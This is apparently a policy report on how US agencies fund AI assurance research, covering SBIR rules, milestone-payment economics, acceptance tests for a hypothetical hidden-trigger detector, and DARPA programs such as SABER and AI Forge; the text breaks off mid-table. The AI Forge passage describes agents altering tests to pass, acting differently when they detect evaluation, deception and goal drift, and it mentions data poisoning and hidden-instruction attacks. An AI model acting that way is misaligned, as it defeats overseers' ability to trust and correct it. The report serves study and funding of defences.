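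Only agencies that must spend more than $100 million a year on SBIR can make breakthrough awards, which implies an outside research budget above about $3.1 billion. They can spend up to 0.5% of that budget on the awards, so an agency with $10 billion for outside research could use up to $50 million of its $320 million SBIR reserve. The law clearly bases the limit on the outside research budget, although the Congressional Research Service gives it as 0.5% of SBIR funds, which would be only $1.6 million in this example.

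An AI assurance company might struggle to raise the matching funds. Agencies may count a lack of private investment in a field as a reason to make an award, yet private investors are the most obvious source of the match. The law does allow the whole match to come from government, for example from a new prototype OT that an agency signs as a result of the breakthrough award.

Agencies do not have to offer these awards, but the law gave eligible agencies 60 days to tell Congress whether they planned to. In April, AFWERX was still waiting for guidance and said its existing matching programs for firms between Phases II and III would continue unchanged.

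### Proposal caps and foreign-risk screening

From fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, every participating agency must limit how many Phase I and direct-to-Phase-II proposals a company can submit. The agency can set the limit per year, solicitation or topic, and can waive it for urgent topics, up to 5% of the total. Wiley's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026) attributes the limit to concern that a few firms submitted so many proposals that they strained reviewers and could crowd out newcomers. Sims also cited a surge in AI-generated proposals.

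Agencies have set different limits on proposals. The Defense Department allows one per topic, so a firm can bid on any number of topics. The Department of Health and Human Services accepts nine applications per company per year across all its components, according to NIH's *Notice of Information* (2026). The Agriculture Department's latest round allows two applications and one award per company, Granted AI reports. Neal said her clients usually submit seven or eight proposals to win one or two awards, so even the limit of nine would leave them room for only one or two more, though these caps would hardly affect a new team with one idea.

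Foreign-risk screening is more likely to affect it. The law requires agencies to reject an applicant if they find a security risk that connects it to anyone on any of eight federal lists, including the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. They must also reject applicants over a risk whose primary source is classified, or over any other risk they decide warrants denial. Reviewers look at a company's foreign investors, debts, patents, licenses and joint ventures, and at its employees' foreign financial ties. For STTR, the checks also cover the partner research institution (Inside Government Contracts, *SBIR/STTR Is Back and the Department of War Is Wasting No Time*, 2026).

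A rejected company can apply again in a later round, but it may not learn why it was rejected, because the law requires agencies to give the reason only "as appropriate" and without compromising security. In May, the Defense Department was still updating the risk matrix it uses to screen proposals and was following a 2024 policy in the meantime.

### The six engineers as a company and as a nonprofit

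Suppose each engineer owns a sixth of the company. At least four must be US citizens or permanent residents, because the rule requires more than half and three would own exactly half. If only four qualify and a venture fund buys 30% of the company, those four will hold about 47% and the company will normally fail the test. If all six qualify, they will hold 70% and the company will pass. The regulation counts stock options and convertible securities as if they were already shares, so the engineers should calculate their percentages before they raise money.

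Next they need a topic. Defense topics go through a preview period in which companies can question the people who wrote them, so the engineers could find out early whether a detector would fit the topic. A Phase I award might pay them to test it on small models. A $1.8 million Phase II award over two years would come to $150,000 per engineer per year, before they paid for any computing. They could also spend up to $6,500 in Phase I and $50,000 in Phase II on business and technical help, such as meeting the government's cybersecurity requirements. If the detector worked, any agency could buy it under Phase III from its own budget.

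If the same six people formed a nonprofit, they could not receive any of these awards directly, but they could join a company's STTR project and do at least 30% of the research. A 30% share would bring them about $540,000 of a $1.8 million award if the money were divided in proportion to the work. The company would hold the award and therefore the Phase III preference, so the nonprofit would need its own agreement with the company to share in later sales.

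Some of the engineers could instead leave and start a company they owned. If the nonprofit supported it with money, contracts or technical help, SBA might treat the two as affiliates and count their employees together. This would hardly matter for a small nonprofit, because the limit is 500 employees. A company formed in the same way from a large university could exceed the limit, unless its founders showed "a clear line of fracture" between the two.

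If the engineers preferred to remain a nonprofit, a prototype OT would probably suit them better, since it is open to nonprofit research institutions.

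## Milestone payments: paying for verified results

DARPA would probably pay the six engineers by milestone, whether they took an SBIR award or a prototype OT. Under DARPA's *Other Transaction Agreement for Prototypes* (2023), a sample agreement for SBIR firms, a company receives a fixed sum each time it completes an agreed stage of the work. A fair price for each stage depends on how likely the team is to complete it. In AI assurance research, the agency and the company may also struggle to agree on what counts as completion.

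### The parts of a milestone plan

The sample agreement sets out the plan in a table that gives each milestone's task, due month, payment and exit criterion, which is the condition for getting paid. For the engineers' hidden-behavior detector, the task might be to test it on models with and without planted triggers, and the exit criterion might be that the detector sorts at least 19 of 20 models correctly.

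The parties also need an acceptance test, a procedure for deciding whether the team has met the criterion. They would have to agree on who trains the 20 models, what kinds of trigger go into them and whether the engineers may see any of the models before the test.

DARPA wants each milestone to be a measurable event, such as a finished test plan or a completed prototype. Status reports do not count, and DARPA's checklist for SBIR firms also rules out monthly milestones (DARPA, 2025). Under the sample agreement, companies must still send DARPA monthly technical and financial reports, but DARPA does not pay for them.

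To get paid, the company submits a report on the milestone. A DARPA technical representative verifies the work in writing, the agreements officer approves it and the company sends an invoice. The Defense Department should pay the invoice within 30 days of accepting it. DARPA's *Other Transaction for Research*, a model agreement for research OTs, gives the representative 15 days, where practicable, to accept the work or reject it and explain what needs correcting. A rejection may therefore just delay the payment.

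If the two sides cannot agree, a DARPA executive and a senior company executive try to reach a joint decision. If they fail, DARPA's deputy director decides whether the company has passed DARPA's test, and the decision is final as far as the law permits.

The government can also stop the work. Under the sample prototype agreement, it must consult the company before giving written notice. The company can only ask to leave, with 60 days' notice, and the government may refuse. After a termination, the two sides negotiate any unsettled matters, including commitments the company cannot cancel, and the government keeps its rights in the data. The model research OT gives a company more freedom if it shares the costs. Either side may then leave if it reasonably concludes that the program will not produce beneficial results, but if the company leaves, the government owes it nothing beyond the last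 completed and paid milestone.

By contrast, DARPA's *Baseline Model Contract (Large Business)*, for awards below $2 million, reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee set in advance. Suppose the parties expect one stage of the detector to cost $250,000 and it costs $400,000. The contractor could recover the extra $150,000 under cost reimbursement if the agency had committed enough money. Under a milestone agreement, the contractor would have to pay the extra itself, but it would keep the savings if the stage cost less than planned. An agency that pays by milestone has to be able to recognize a good result, rather than check timesheets and invoices as it would when reimbursing costs.

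### What a milestone has to pay

Suppose a stage costs a team $250,000 and the team has an 80% chance of passing. If the agency pays $250,000 only if the team passes, the team receives $200,000 on average and so loses an average of $50,000. To break even on average, it needs a payment of at least $312,500 ($250,000 ÷ 0.8) for passing.

The same reasoning works for a plan with several stages. Let milestone k cost cₖ and pay mₖ, and let pₖ be the chance of passing it once the team has passed the earlier ones. Work stops at the first failure. The team reaches milestone k with probability p₁ × … × pₖ₋₁, a product that equals 1 for the first milestone. It then spends cₖ for certain and receives mₖ with probability pₖ. A risk-neutral team, meaning one that cares only about its average result, enters when

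Σₖ (p₁ × … × pₖ₋₁)(pₖmₖ − cₖ) ≥ 0

Here is an invented plan for the detector, in which the team spends $50,000 a month for 15 months:

| Milestone | Months | Cost | Chance of passing | Break-even payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan and practice models | 2 | $100,000 | 100% | $100,000 |
| Detector that works on small models | 5 | $250,000 | 80% | $312,500 |
| At least 19 of 20 unseen models sorted correctly | 6 | $300,000 | 50% | $600,000 |
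| Documented tool delivered | 2 | $100,000 | 100% | $100,000 |

If the agency paid only the cost of each stage, the team would lose an average of $170,000, with $50,000 lost on the second stage and $120,000 on the third.

The break-even payments add up to $1,112,500 for work that costs $750,000, but the agency pays the full amount only if the team passes every stage, which happens 40% of the time. On average the agency pays $630,000, which is also what the team spends on average, since some attempts end early. An agency that reimbursed costs and stopped the work at the same points would also spend an average of $630,000, before any fee.

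Milestones at break-even prices therefore do not save the government money on average. They move the risk of failure to the team and give the team a stronger reason to succeed. The price a team asks for can also show how confident it is, because engineers who put their chance of passing the second stage at 50% would need a $500,000 payment for that stage to break even. But an overconfident team would ask for less than a realistic one, so an agency that chose on price alone might pick the overconfident team.

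Few six-person companies can be risk-neutral. Under the break-even plan, the engineers have a 20% chance of losing $250,000, a 40% chance of losing $237,500 and a 40% chance of gaining $362,500. Either loss could close the company, so a careful team would ask for more than the break-even price or for an easier exit criterion.

Holding money back until late in the project also raises the price. If the agency cut the second payment by $62,500, it would have to raise the third by $125,000 to compensate, because the team is half as likely to receive the third payment as the second.

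The engineers also need enough cash to last until each payment arrives. Their peak cash need is the largest gap between what they have spent and what they have received. If the agency paid on the day they completed each stage, the peak would be $250,000, just before the second payment. If the agency took 15 days to review each milestone and 30 to pay, and the engineers kept working in the meantime, the peak would be $325,000. With a single payment at the end, it would be at least $750,000. Shorter stages or advance payments would reduce the peak. DARPA's sample agreement allows advance payments in return for extra financial reports.

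The sample agreement is stricter on price. Under its drafting instructions, payments "must reflect the actual comprehensive costs to achieve milestone completion." A strict reading would rule out the extra $62,500 in the second payment. But the payment clause itself refers to "value received by the Government," which would be easier to reconcile with a charge for risk.

A team paid at cost can still break even if it is almost certain to meet the exit criteria, for example because the criteria require it to run a test and report the result, whatever it is. It might also accept a loss in the hope of later sales. In the invented plan, the team loses $170,000 on average and completes the project 40% of the time, so it would need $425,000 in profit from later sales when it does complete the project to break even overall.

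### CLARA's metrics and CASTOR's payments

DARPA has applied this method to AI assurance in Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), a program it opened to proposals in February 2026. According to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), industry usually tacks automated reasoning, which draws conclusions from explicit logical rules, onto a large language model or similar system, and the resulting assurance is weak. CLARA aims to build the reasoning into the learning system, so that software can prove the system's answers and people can follow the proofs.

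The program's general terms come from DARPA's *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025), which covers small, fast and risky projects run by its Defense Sciences Office. Every award under the announcement is a prototype OT with fixed payable milestones. DARPA may fund only the first phase of a project, or make funding for the second depend on the first phase's results and the money available. It aims to sign awards within 120 days of publishing a topic. For CLARA, DARPA (2026) set a target award date of June 16 and an expected start date of June 22.

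An award under DARPA's CLARA program can be worth up to $2 million, including any costs the team pays itself. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports a 15-month first phase and an optional 9-month second phase, with payments for demonstrations, reports and taking part in program events.

DARPA's answers to applicants' questions (2026) cap ordinary milestone payments at $1.94 million per team and incentive payments for two hackathons at $60,000 in total. Only the top team in each hackathon can receive the incentive payment, but every team building a new AI approach has to budget as though it will win both. Teams must also pay for their own computing.

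Even a small team certain to meet every milestone would need a good deal of cash. For example, if it spent $1.94 million evenly over two years and DARPA paid it in eight quarterly sums of $242,500, each 45 days after the quarter ended, the team would need about $364,000 to cover its spending until the payments arrived.

*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, a presentation by the program's manager (Grosof, 2026), describes what the systems should achieve. In the first phase, a system must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. Its answers must be fully verifiable, with an error rate no higher than the best existing system's. It must also be more reliable than a conventionally built system on a task that uses both learning and reasoning.

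The time needed to compute an answer must grow no faster than a polynomial function of the size of the knowledge supplied, which rules out methods whose running time grows exponentially. In the second phase, the team must add another kind of machine learning, keep training time within the same limit, and train the system with less data than existing methods need.

Some of these targets depend on which existing systems a team tries to match or beat. Each team proposes those systems, along with its own application and data, and an independent validation team then checks the results. One applicant asked whether teams would tailor their methods to the validation team's hackathon scenarios. DARPA replied that hackathon performance was only part of one of six metrics, and that most of the others used the teams' own applications.

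That reduces the risk that teams will tailor their work to the hackathons, but a team could still choose an application where the existing systems are easy to beat. DARPA guards against this by reviewing the choice before making an award.

DARPA also expects teams to release their software and algorithms as open source, and strongly prefers that they use open data. Openness suits assurance research because outsiders can look for mistakes the validation team missed. It also makes it harder to profit from selling the software later, so CLARA's milestone payments need to cover more of a team's costs and risk.

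DARPA's *Cathode Advancements in Science and Technology for Oxygen Resistance (CASTOR)* (2026), a notice for a hardware program under the same announcement, lists what teams must do for each payment. They are developing cathodes, the parts that supply electrons to satellite thrusters, that can run on air or water. The first phase is worth up to $350,000:

| Month | Main requirements for payment |
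|---|---|
| 1 | Attend the opening meeting, present the concept and name the staff |
| 2 | Present a detailed design and test plan, with all staff working at the planned level |
| 3 | Report on a test of at least 1 hour |
| 6 | Report on a test of at least 10 hours, and hand over the raw data and analysis software |
| 8 | Report on a test of at least 100 hours, hand over the data and document the design |
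| 9 | Deliver the final report |

The teams must compare their results with performance targets, such as using less than 50 watts per ampere of current, but the schedule does not make payment depend on hitting them. It does seem to require tests of a minimum length, so a team whose cathode kept failing after 40 minutes might not be able to claim the payment for month 3.

DARPA decides separately whether to fund a second phase. Meeting the first-phase targets does not guarantee one, and a team that misses them may still get it if its approach is innovative enough. The second phase is worth up to $550,000 and ends with a 1,000-hour test and delivery of a working cathode.

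This arrangement would suit the engineers' detector. The engineers could earn the early payments by running well-designed tests, and DARPA could use the results to decide whether the detector deserved more funding.

### Cargo spacecraft and fusion plants

NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services program (COTS) has the longest record of milestone payments for a major new technology. In 2006, NASA signed agreements with SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. It paid fixed sums for steps such as raising private money, completing design reviews and flying test missions.

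Rocketplane Kistler did not raise the private money its agreement required. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007, having paid the company about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and held a new competition with the money left over. Orbital Sciences won it in 2008. SpaceX's spacecraft reached the station in 2012 and Orbital's in 2013.

NASA could drop Rocketplane Kistler early because the company had missed fundraising milestones, which are easy to check, so NASA did not have to judge whether its rocket would work. The final test, whether a spacecraft reached the station, was also hard to dispute.

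In December 2008, before either company had reached the space station, NASA awarded SpaceX a $1.6 billion cargo contract and Orbital a $1.9 billion one. Having NASA as a customer helps explain why they put so much of their own money into development. An AI assurance team might accept similar terms if an agency planned to buy its tool.

The Energy Department's milestone program for fusion power involves harder judgments. In May 2023, the department selected eight companies for an initial $46 million and expected them to cover more than half of the cost themselves. Their early deliverables included preliminary designs for pilot power plants and plans for developing the technology. The department therefore has to judge technical documents years before anyone can test a finished plant. AI assurance poses a similar problem, but a claim that a model has no hidden behavior may never get a test as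 clear as whether a finished plant produces power.

### Writing acceptance tests for assurance

A team can game an acceptance test if it knows what the test contains. If the engineers know which triggers the agency will plant, they can tune the detector to find those triggers and still miss others. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that keeps adjusting its software to raise its score on a known benchmark may produce a tool that works only on that benchmark.

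The usual remedy is a held-out test, which the buyer or an independent evaluator keeps secret until the tool is finished. The test's size and pass mark affect how often it passes a weak tool or fails a good one. Suppose the agency uses 20 unseen models and requires 19 correct answers. A detector that is right 80% of the time would pass only about 7% of such tests, but one that is right 95% of the time would fail about 26% of them. With 100 models and a pass mark of 90, the weaker detector would pass less than 1% of the time and the better one would fail about 1% of the time. The larger test costs more to prepare, but with the smaller one, a team would have to charge for the risk that a good detector fails by chance.

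Retakes can undermine a held-out test. DARPA tells its representatives to explain what was wrong when they reject a milestone. This helps when a report lacks a chapter, but with a secret test, the explanation may reveal enough for the engineers to fix the detector for those models alone. The agency could train new models for each attempt, but it would still have to limit the number of attempts, because a detector that is right 80% of the time has about a 19% chance of passing the 20-model test at least once in three tries.

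Paying only for success also discourages engineers from reporting useful negative results. Suppose the engineers find that their detector catches planted triggers but misses hidden behavior that arose in ordinary training. This could be the project's most valuable finding for an agency about to rely on such detectors. If the milestone pays only for successful detection, the engineers earn nothing for this finding and have a reason to leave the failures out of their report.

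An agency can avoid this by paying for a completed experiment. The two sides agree in advance how many models the team will test, what it will compare and how it will analyze the results. The agency then pays for a full report whatever the outcome. DARPA's possible CASTOR deliverables include registered reports, in which reviewers approve the study plan before anyone knows the results.

In the invented plan for the detector, requiring only a completed experiment at the third milestone, instead of a pass mark, would raise the chance of payment from 50% to nearly 100% and cut the break-even price from $600,000 to about $300,000. The agency would then pay for some failures, but it could still stop before the final stage. It would also need some protection against careless work. CASTOR's requirements for staffing, raw data and analysis software would help, because they let the agency see who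 did the work and repeat the analysis.

Sometimes the buyer cannot tell whether the evidence supports the claim. Suppose an agency promises an AI developer a milestone payment for showing that its model is unlikely to cause serious harm by pursuing goals nobody intended. The developer submits a long report. A specialist who reads it thinks the conclusion is probably right, but only because the model is not yet capable enough to do such harm. The specialist finds little in the report to show that the developer's safeguards work.

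An official would then have to decide whether to pay for a conclusion that was probably correct but poorly supported. The exit criterion would need to specify whether payment was for the conclusion or the quality of the evidence. Few purchasing offices could judge the evidence without specialists.

An independent evaluator can supply that expertise, but the milestone agreement should give it access to failed tests and confidential records as well as the final report. A report that leaves out failed tests can make a company's safeguards look stronger than they are.

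The evaluator should also have no stake in the result, which may be difficult in a small field. According to Grosof, CLARA's validation team might develop a general reasoning system that the competing teams could build on. It could then be judging work based on its own software. An agency could reduce this conflict of interest by having a different group evaluate that work and paying that group a fixed sum for a completed review, whether or not it was favorable.

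## AI assurance work bought so far

The small prototype OTs that DARPA offered for CLARA follow a pattern it set in 2018 with its AI Exploration program. DARPA has also bought AI assurance research through ordinary contracts. In 2026 it began a third arrangement, in which a nonprofit passes money on to universities.

### AI Exploration

Every award under DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018) was a prototype OT worth at most $1 million, including any costs the team paid itself. DARPA published each topic separately, and teams proposed a feasibility study of three to nine months followed by an optional proof of concept of nine to 15 months. DARPA expected the two together to take no more than 18 months. It paid a fixed sum for each completed milestone and aimed to go from an idea to the start of work in under 90 days.

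The program was meant to show whether an idea was feasible and whether its field was ready for more money. DARPA planned no purchases after the second phase, but it could extend an agreement to develop a promising prototype further.

The six engineers' 15-month plan for their detector would have exceeded this limit, because its break-even payments total $1,112,500. If DARPA paid for a completed experiment instead of a passed test at the third milestone, the total would fall to about $812,500, which is within the limit.

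At least two AI Exploration topics concerned robustness. The first, Quantifying Ensemble Diversity for Robust Machine Learning, dealt with ensembles, which are groups of models that classify the same input together. An altered image that fools one model may not fool the others if they work differently enough. DARPA noted evidence that diverse ensembles resist such attacks better, but said the theory lagged behind practice and called for proposals to develop it. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA issues machine learning funding opp* reported the call, which opened in July 2019.

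The second topic came a year later, with DARPA's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020). According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, it aimed to trace deceptive attacks back to the tools that produced them. DOT&E's *RED* (2022), a project summary from the Pentagon's testing office, covers both falsified media that deceive people and inputs that deceive machines. This kind of product is easier to accept or reject on delivery than a theory of ensembles, because a buyer can fairly easily make attacks with known tools and check whether the software identifies those tools.

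DARPA continued the program. About 200 people attended its two AI Forward workshops on trustworthy AI in 2023, and DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023) says their ideas would inform the agency's next exploratory AI projects. A more recent announcement, listed in Granted AI's *Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)*, still gives researchers 18 months to determine whether a concept is feasible.

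These notices establish what DARPA asked for and the most it would pay. They do not identify the winners or what the winners found.

### SABER and DARPA's larger programs

DARPA pays more for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a program on attacking and securing military AI. SABER deals with deliberate attacks. According to DARPA's *SABER*, much of the earlier research dealt with natural causes of failure, such as field conditions that differ from the training data.

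SABER's main product is a red team. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that DARPA would combine the winning companies into a single team, so a company with expertise only in cyberattacks could bid without a partner with expertise in physical attacks. The targets include a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA planned to vary how much it told the attackers about each system to see how much inside knowledge matters.

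DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) allowed either a procurement contract or an OT. At least two of the awards appear to be FAR contracts, because their numbers, HR001126CE029 and HR001126CE030, include the letter C, which the Defense Department uses for contracts.

BAE Systems won the second award, according to DARPA's award notice of February 2026. GovContractFinder, a commercial database, lists that award at $3,888,370. Its entry for the first award (2026) omits the winner but lists a value of $4,699,075, which matches the $4.7 million Lockheed Martin contract reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*.

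In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a third award of $4 million over two years to develop software and take part in field tests. Kitware calls it a contract, but companies often use that word for OTs too. The three awards total about $12.6 million. Kitware's work will run until about 2028, so it is too early to judge the results.

DARPA has not explained why it chose contracts, but a company like Lockheed Martin has less to gain from an OT than a start-up does. Lockheed Martin already has the accounting systems that a FAR contract requires, and a prototype OT could have made it subject to the cost-sharing rule.

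Two other DARPA programs have covered similar ground:

- Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), from 2019, sought theory, algorithms and evaluation methods for systems under attack. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)* allowed contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and OTs.
- Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), from 2024, concerns how to evaluate and guarantee what an AI system can do. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024) applied the FAR's pricing rules to any procurement contracts. In Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, the company describes its part, called MAGNET, as a set of tools for evaluating large general-purpose models.

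### AI Forge

AI Forge covers more of the field than any of these programs. DARPA leads it with the National Science Foundation, in collaboration with CAISI. The White House called for the program in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA argues that companies neglect the problems in the agenda because solving them brings no immediate commercial return.

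The agenda for the first round of funding contains 15 research challenges:

| Area | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the internal causes of a model's behavior and use them to predict it; trace failures that develop over many steps, without seeing inside the model; automate explanations and check that they are true; reconstruct why an AI agent took a series of actions; evaluate AI-generated science that exceeds human expertise |
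| Control | Build models that recognize their own uncertainty and defer to people; record where every component came from, including those made by AI; confine agents to secure environments; correct or pause an agent while it is working; design tests that predict performance in real use |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstand poisoned training data; defend against attackers that adapt; keep groups of agents working when some have been subverted; protect models that continue to learn in use; create credible benchmarks for robustness |

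Three of the control challenges concern AI systems that pursue goals their operators did not intend. In the challenge on deferring to people, DARPA distinguishes two causes. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when a coding agent rewarded for passing tests learns to alter the tests. Or a model may learn something that works in training but fails badly in a new situation, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. DARPA wants models that stop and ask for guidance when the stakes are high, and tests to show that they do so reliably.

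In the challenge on secure environments, DARPA assumes that the agent may not be trustworthy. Checking every action in advance would be too slow, so DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and checking the rest afterward or by sampling.

The challenge on predictive tests addresses agents that recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. DARPA proposes tests that change over time, disrupt the agent's surroundings and check for deception and "goal drift". It also wants estimates of rare catastrophic failures, which average scores can hide.

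The engineers' detector would fit the robustness challenge on poisoned training data. DARPA warns that a very small number of manipulated files can plant a hidden trigger, and it wants tests that reveal the effects even when nobody can find the files.

Their company could not apply on its own, however. According to *About AI Forge*, a guide from GovSignals, which runs the program's website, only US universities and military academies can apply. The engineers could join a university's team as an industry partner if Riverside Research, which manages the awards, approved.

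Each university can submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. A governing council from the sponsoring agencies invites some teams to pitch and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university for a 12-month project, and the team presents its results to the council at the end.

Neither GovSignals' guide nor DARPA's program page identifies the legal instrument between DARPA and Riverside. The program page says only that a nonprofit will administer the forum. AI Forge therefore cannot be counted as an OT or a FAR contract, although it has an intermediary between the agency and the researchers, as a consortium does.

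DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information published in June, anticipated projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round capped them at $1.5 million. The cap covers labor and overhead but not computing, which teams estimate separately. According to *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a presentation by the program's manager, projects also receive credits to use frontier models. These credits could make a large difference to research on misaligned goals, since the most capable models are expensive to study.

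AI companies helped define the challenges, which is a drawback because the companies whose models most need scrutiny have had a say in which problems the government studies. The results should still be fairly open to outside checks, because DARPA expects teams to release their work under permissive open-source licenses.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities. In August, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, and another page on its site, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, said the first round had closed. A later version of GovSignals' page, from November 25, lists nine challenges for the second round but no winners from the first. The new challenges include controlling AI systems that carry out research and development by themselves. A fourth area, called AI assurance, covers verifying difficult results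 and whether a system still deserves trust as conditions change.

So AI Forge shows that the government wants to buy research on misaligned goals, but not yet that it has bought any.

### Testing, red-teaming and monitoring

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office buys tests for systems the department might use. In February 2024 it chose Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, for a one-year project to develop ways to test large language models. That year it also ran a public "bias bounty" that paid people for finding biased behavior in a chatbot.

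The office then worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, on a crowdsourced red-team exercise for military medicine. In January 2025 the department announced that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested three models on summarizing notes and giving medical advice, and had reported more than 800 possible weaknesses. The department can have developers investigate those findings, but the total does not show how often the models would make such mistakes with patients.

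ARPA-H's PRECISE-AI program addresses a later stage, when hospitals already use a system. It seeks tools that detect declines in a clinical AI system's performance and help correct them. The right diagnosis may not be known for months, so these tools have to find an earlier sign that the system has begun to fail.

The Department of Homeland Security's Silicon Valley Innovation Program uses OTs to pay start-ups in phases, and a company must do well in one phase to be considered for the next. Phased payment would suit an AI testing tool that an agency wanted to try cheaply before adopting, if the department still has its OT authority.

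SBIR can fund similar tools. DARPA's topic on a testbed for deceptive AI agents shows that at least one defense office wants them, but a topic only invites proposals.

### CAISI's access without a purchase

CAISI gets some of the same evidence without paying for it. By October 2026, the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name was part of a wider switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence," which *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes.

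NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of their systems. It concentrates on demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024, according to the wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* (EA Crux Project, 2025). NIST also lists a pre-release test of a model, conducted jointly with the British government's institute. Government specialists examine the developer's model for free, and the government learns about the model before the public can use it.

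The center does not need an agreement for every model it evaluates. It has also evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, so anyone with enough computing power can run it.

The government pays no purchase price for this kind of access, though it must supply staff time and computing, and it can test frontier models that outside researchers often cannot study closely. But a developer can decline, and an access agreement does not by itself oblige anyone to build a new tool. For example, CAISI could ask to test a model for hidden triggers, but it would first need a detector, which someone would have to pay for.

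The arrangement also depends on an organization that is changing. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The center has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. The move could give the center's findings more weight in White House decisions, but it may also make developers more careful about what they volunteer.

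### What the government buys often and rarely

Adversarial robustness is the most common subject among these purchases. GARD, SABER and both AI Exploration topics deal with it, as does a third of the first AI Forge agenda. Tools for testing and evaluation are the second most common. DARPA has also used a prize, the AI Cyber Challenge, to pay for AI systems that find and fix software flaws.

Robustness research suits the military's way of buying. A defense office can easily show that protecting a drone from attack is relevant to its mission, as the prototype statute requires. The result is also comparatively easy to check, since testers can see whether an attack on a test vehicle works. Researchers can do much of the work on small models or on equipment the department already owns.

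Research on misaligned goals in frontier models is harder to buy in all these respects. The mission may be years away, an acceptance test may miss the behavior that matters, and the researchers need access to models that belong to someone else. AI Forge is the only program above with this research as its main subject, and it has not yet announced an award.

The wording of an award can obscure which problem the work addresses. University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes work to keep language models "aligned with their intended goals". That part of the project protects models from people who try to trick them, for instance by hiding instructions in a document. A keyword search for "aligned" would find this award, although protecting models from tricks is a different problem from preventing them from developing unintended goals during training.

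The sums for assurance work are modest. Each of the Defense Department's agreements with frontier AI companies has a ceiling of $200 million, roughly 16 times the three SABER awards combined, and those agreements mainly buy AI systems and services, not assurance research.

The public records are too poor to support a precise count. The notices for AI Exploration, RED and SABER all use industry code 541715, which covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, so a search by that code would return satellite thrusters along with AI red teams. GovContractFinder's entries also list the location of the SABER work as Arlington, Virginia. That is DARPA's address, but Lockheed Martin's laboratory is in New Jersey and BAE's is in New Hampshire.

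Knowing the award number may not help either. *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064* (Cox) is a journalist's request to the Defense Department for the contract and invoices behind one award to Scale AI. The "9" in the middle of the number suggests that the award is an OT. The department opened the case in December 2024 and later estimated that it would finish in April 2025, but it still had not answered the request that September.

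Intermediaries also make it harder to trace who did which research. If DARPA reports only its payments to Riverside Research, for example, the database will not show which universities studied deception and which studied data poisoning. The records are good enough to show steady demand for work on robustness and testing, but not to show how much the government spends on AI assurance research or to rule out that it has paid for work on misaligned goals under a general title.

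| Purchase or agreement | Buyer and instrument | Sum and length | Required product | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Exploration topics on robustness | DARPA, prototype OTs | Up to $1 million and about 18 months each under the 2018 rules | Theory of diverse ensembles; tools to trace deceptive attacks | Winners and findings not in the notices |
| SABER, Lockheed Martin | DARPA, apparently a FAR contract | $4.7 million from February 2026 | Ways to assess how vulnerable military AI is to attack | Too early |
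| SABER, BAE Systems | DARPA, apparently a FAR contract | $3.9 million from February 2026 | Part of the same effort | Too early |
| SABER, Kitware | DARPA, described as a contract | $4 million over two years from May 2026 | Software and field tests | Too early |
| AI Forge, first round | DARPA and the National Science Foundation, subcontracts through Riverside Research | Up to $1.5 million and 12 months each | University research on one of 15 challenges | No winners listed by late November 2026 |
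| Medical red-team exercise | Defense Department AI office, instrument unclear | Sum unclear; results announced January 2025 | Weaknesses in three language models | More than 800 possible weaknesses |
| Model testing agreements | CAISI, voluntary agreements | No purchase price | Access to models for evaluation | Joint US-UK test of an unreleased model |

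## Control over deliverables: rights, publication, inspection and use

The Defense Department's agreements with frontier AI companies led to a public dispute in 2026 over who decides how the military uses a model. An agency that buys AI assurance research has to settle the same question for a smaller product, as well as who may use the code and data, who may publish the findings and what the government may inspect. The rules differ among FAR contracts, SBIR awards and OTs.

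### Who may use the code and data

An agency does not automatically get to use everything it funds. If the six engineers deliver their hidden-behavior detector, the agency's rights in the code depend on the legal instrument and often on who paid to develop each part.

| Instrument | What the government may do with the code | How long the limits last |
|---|---|---|
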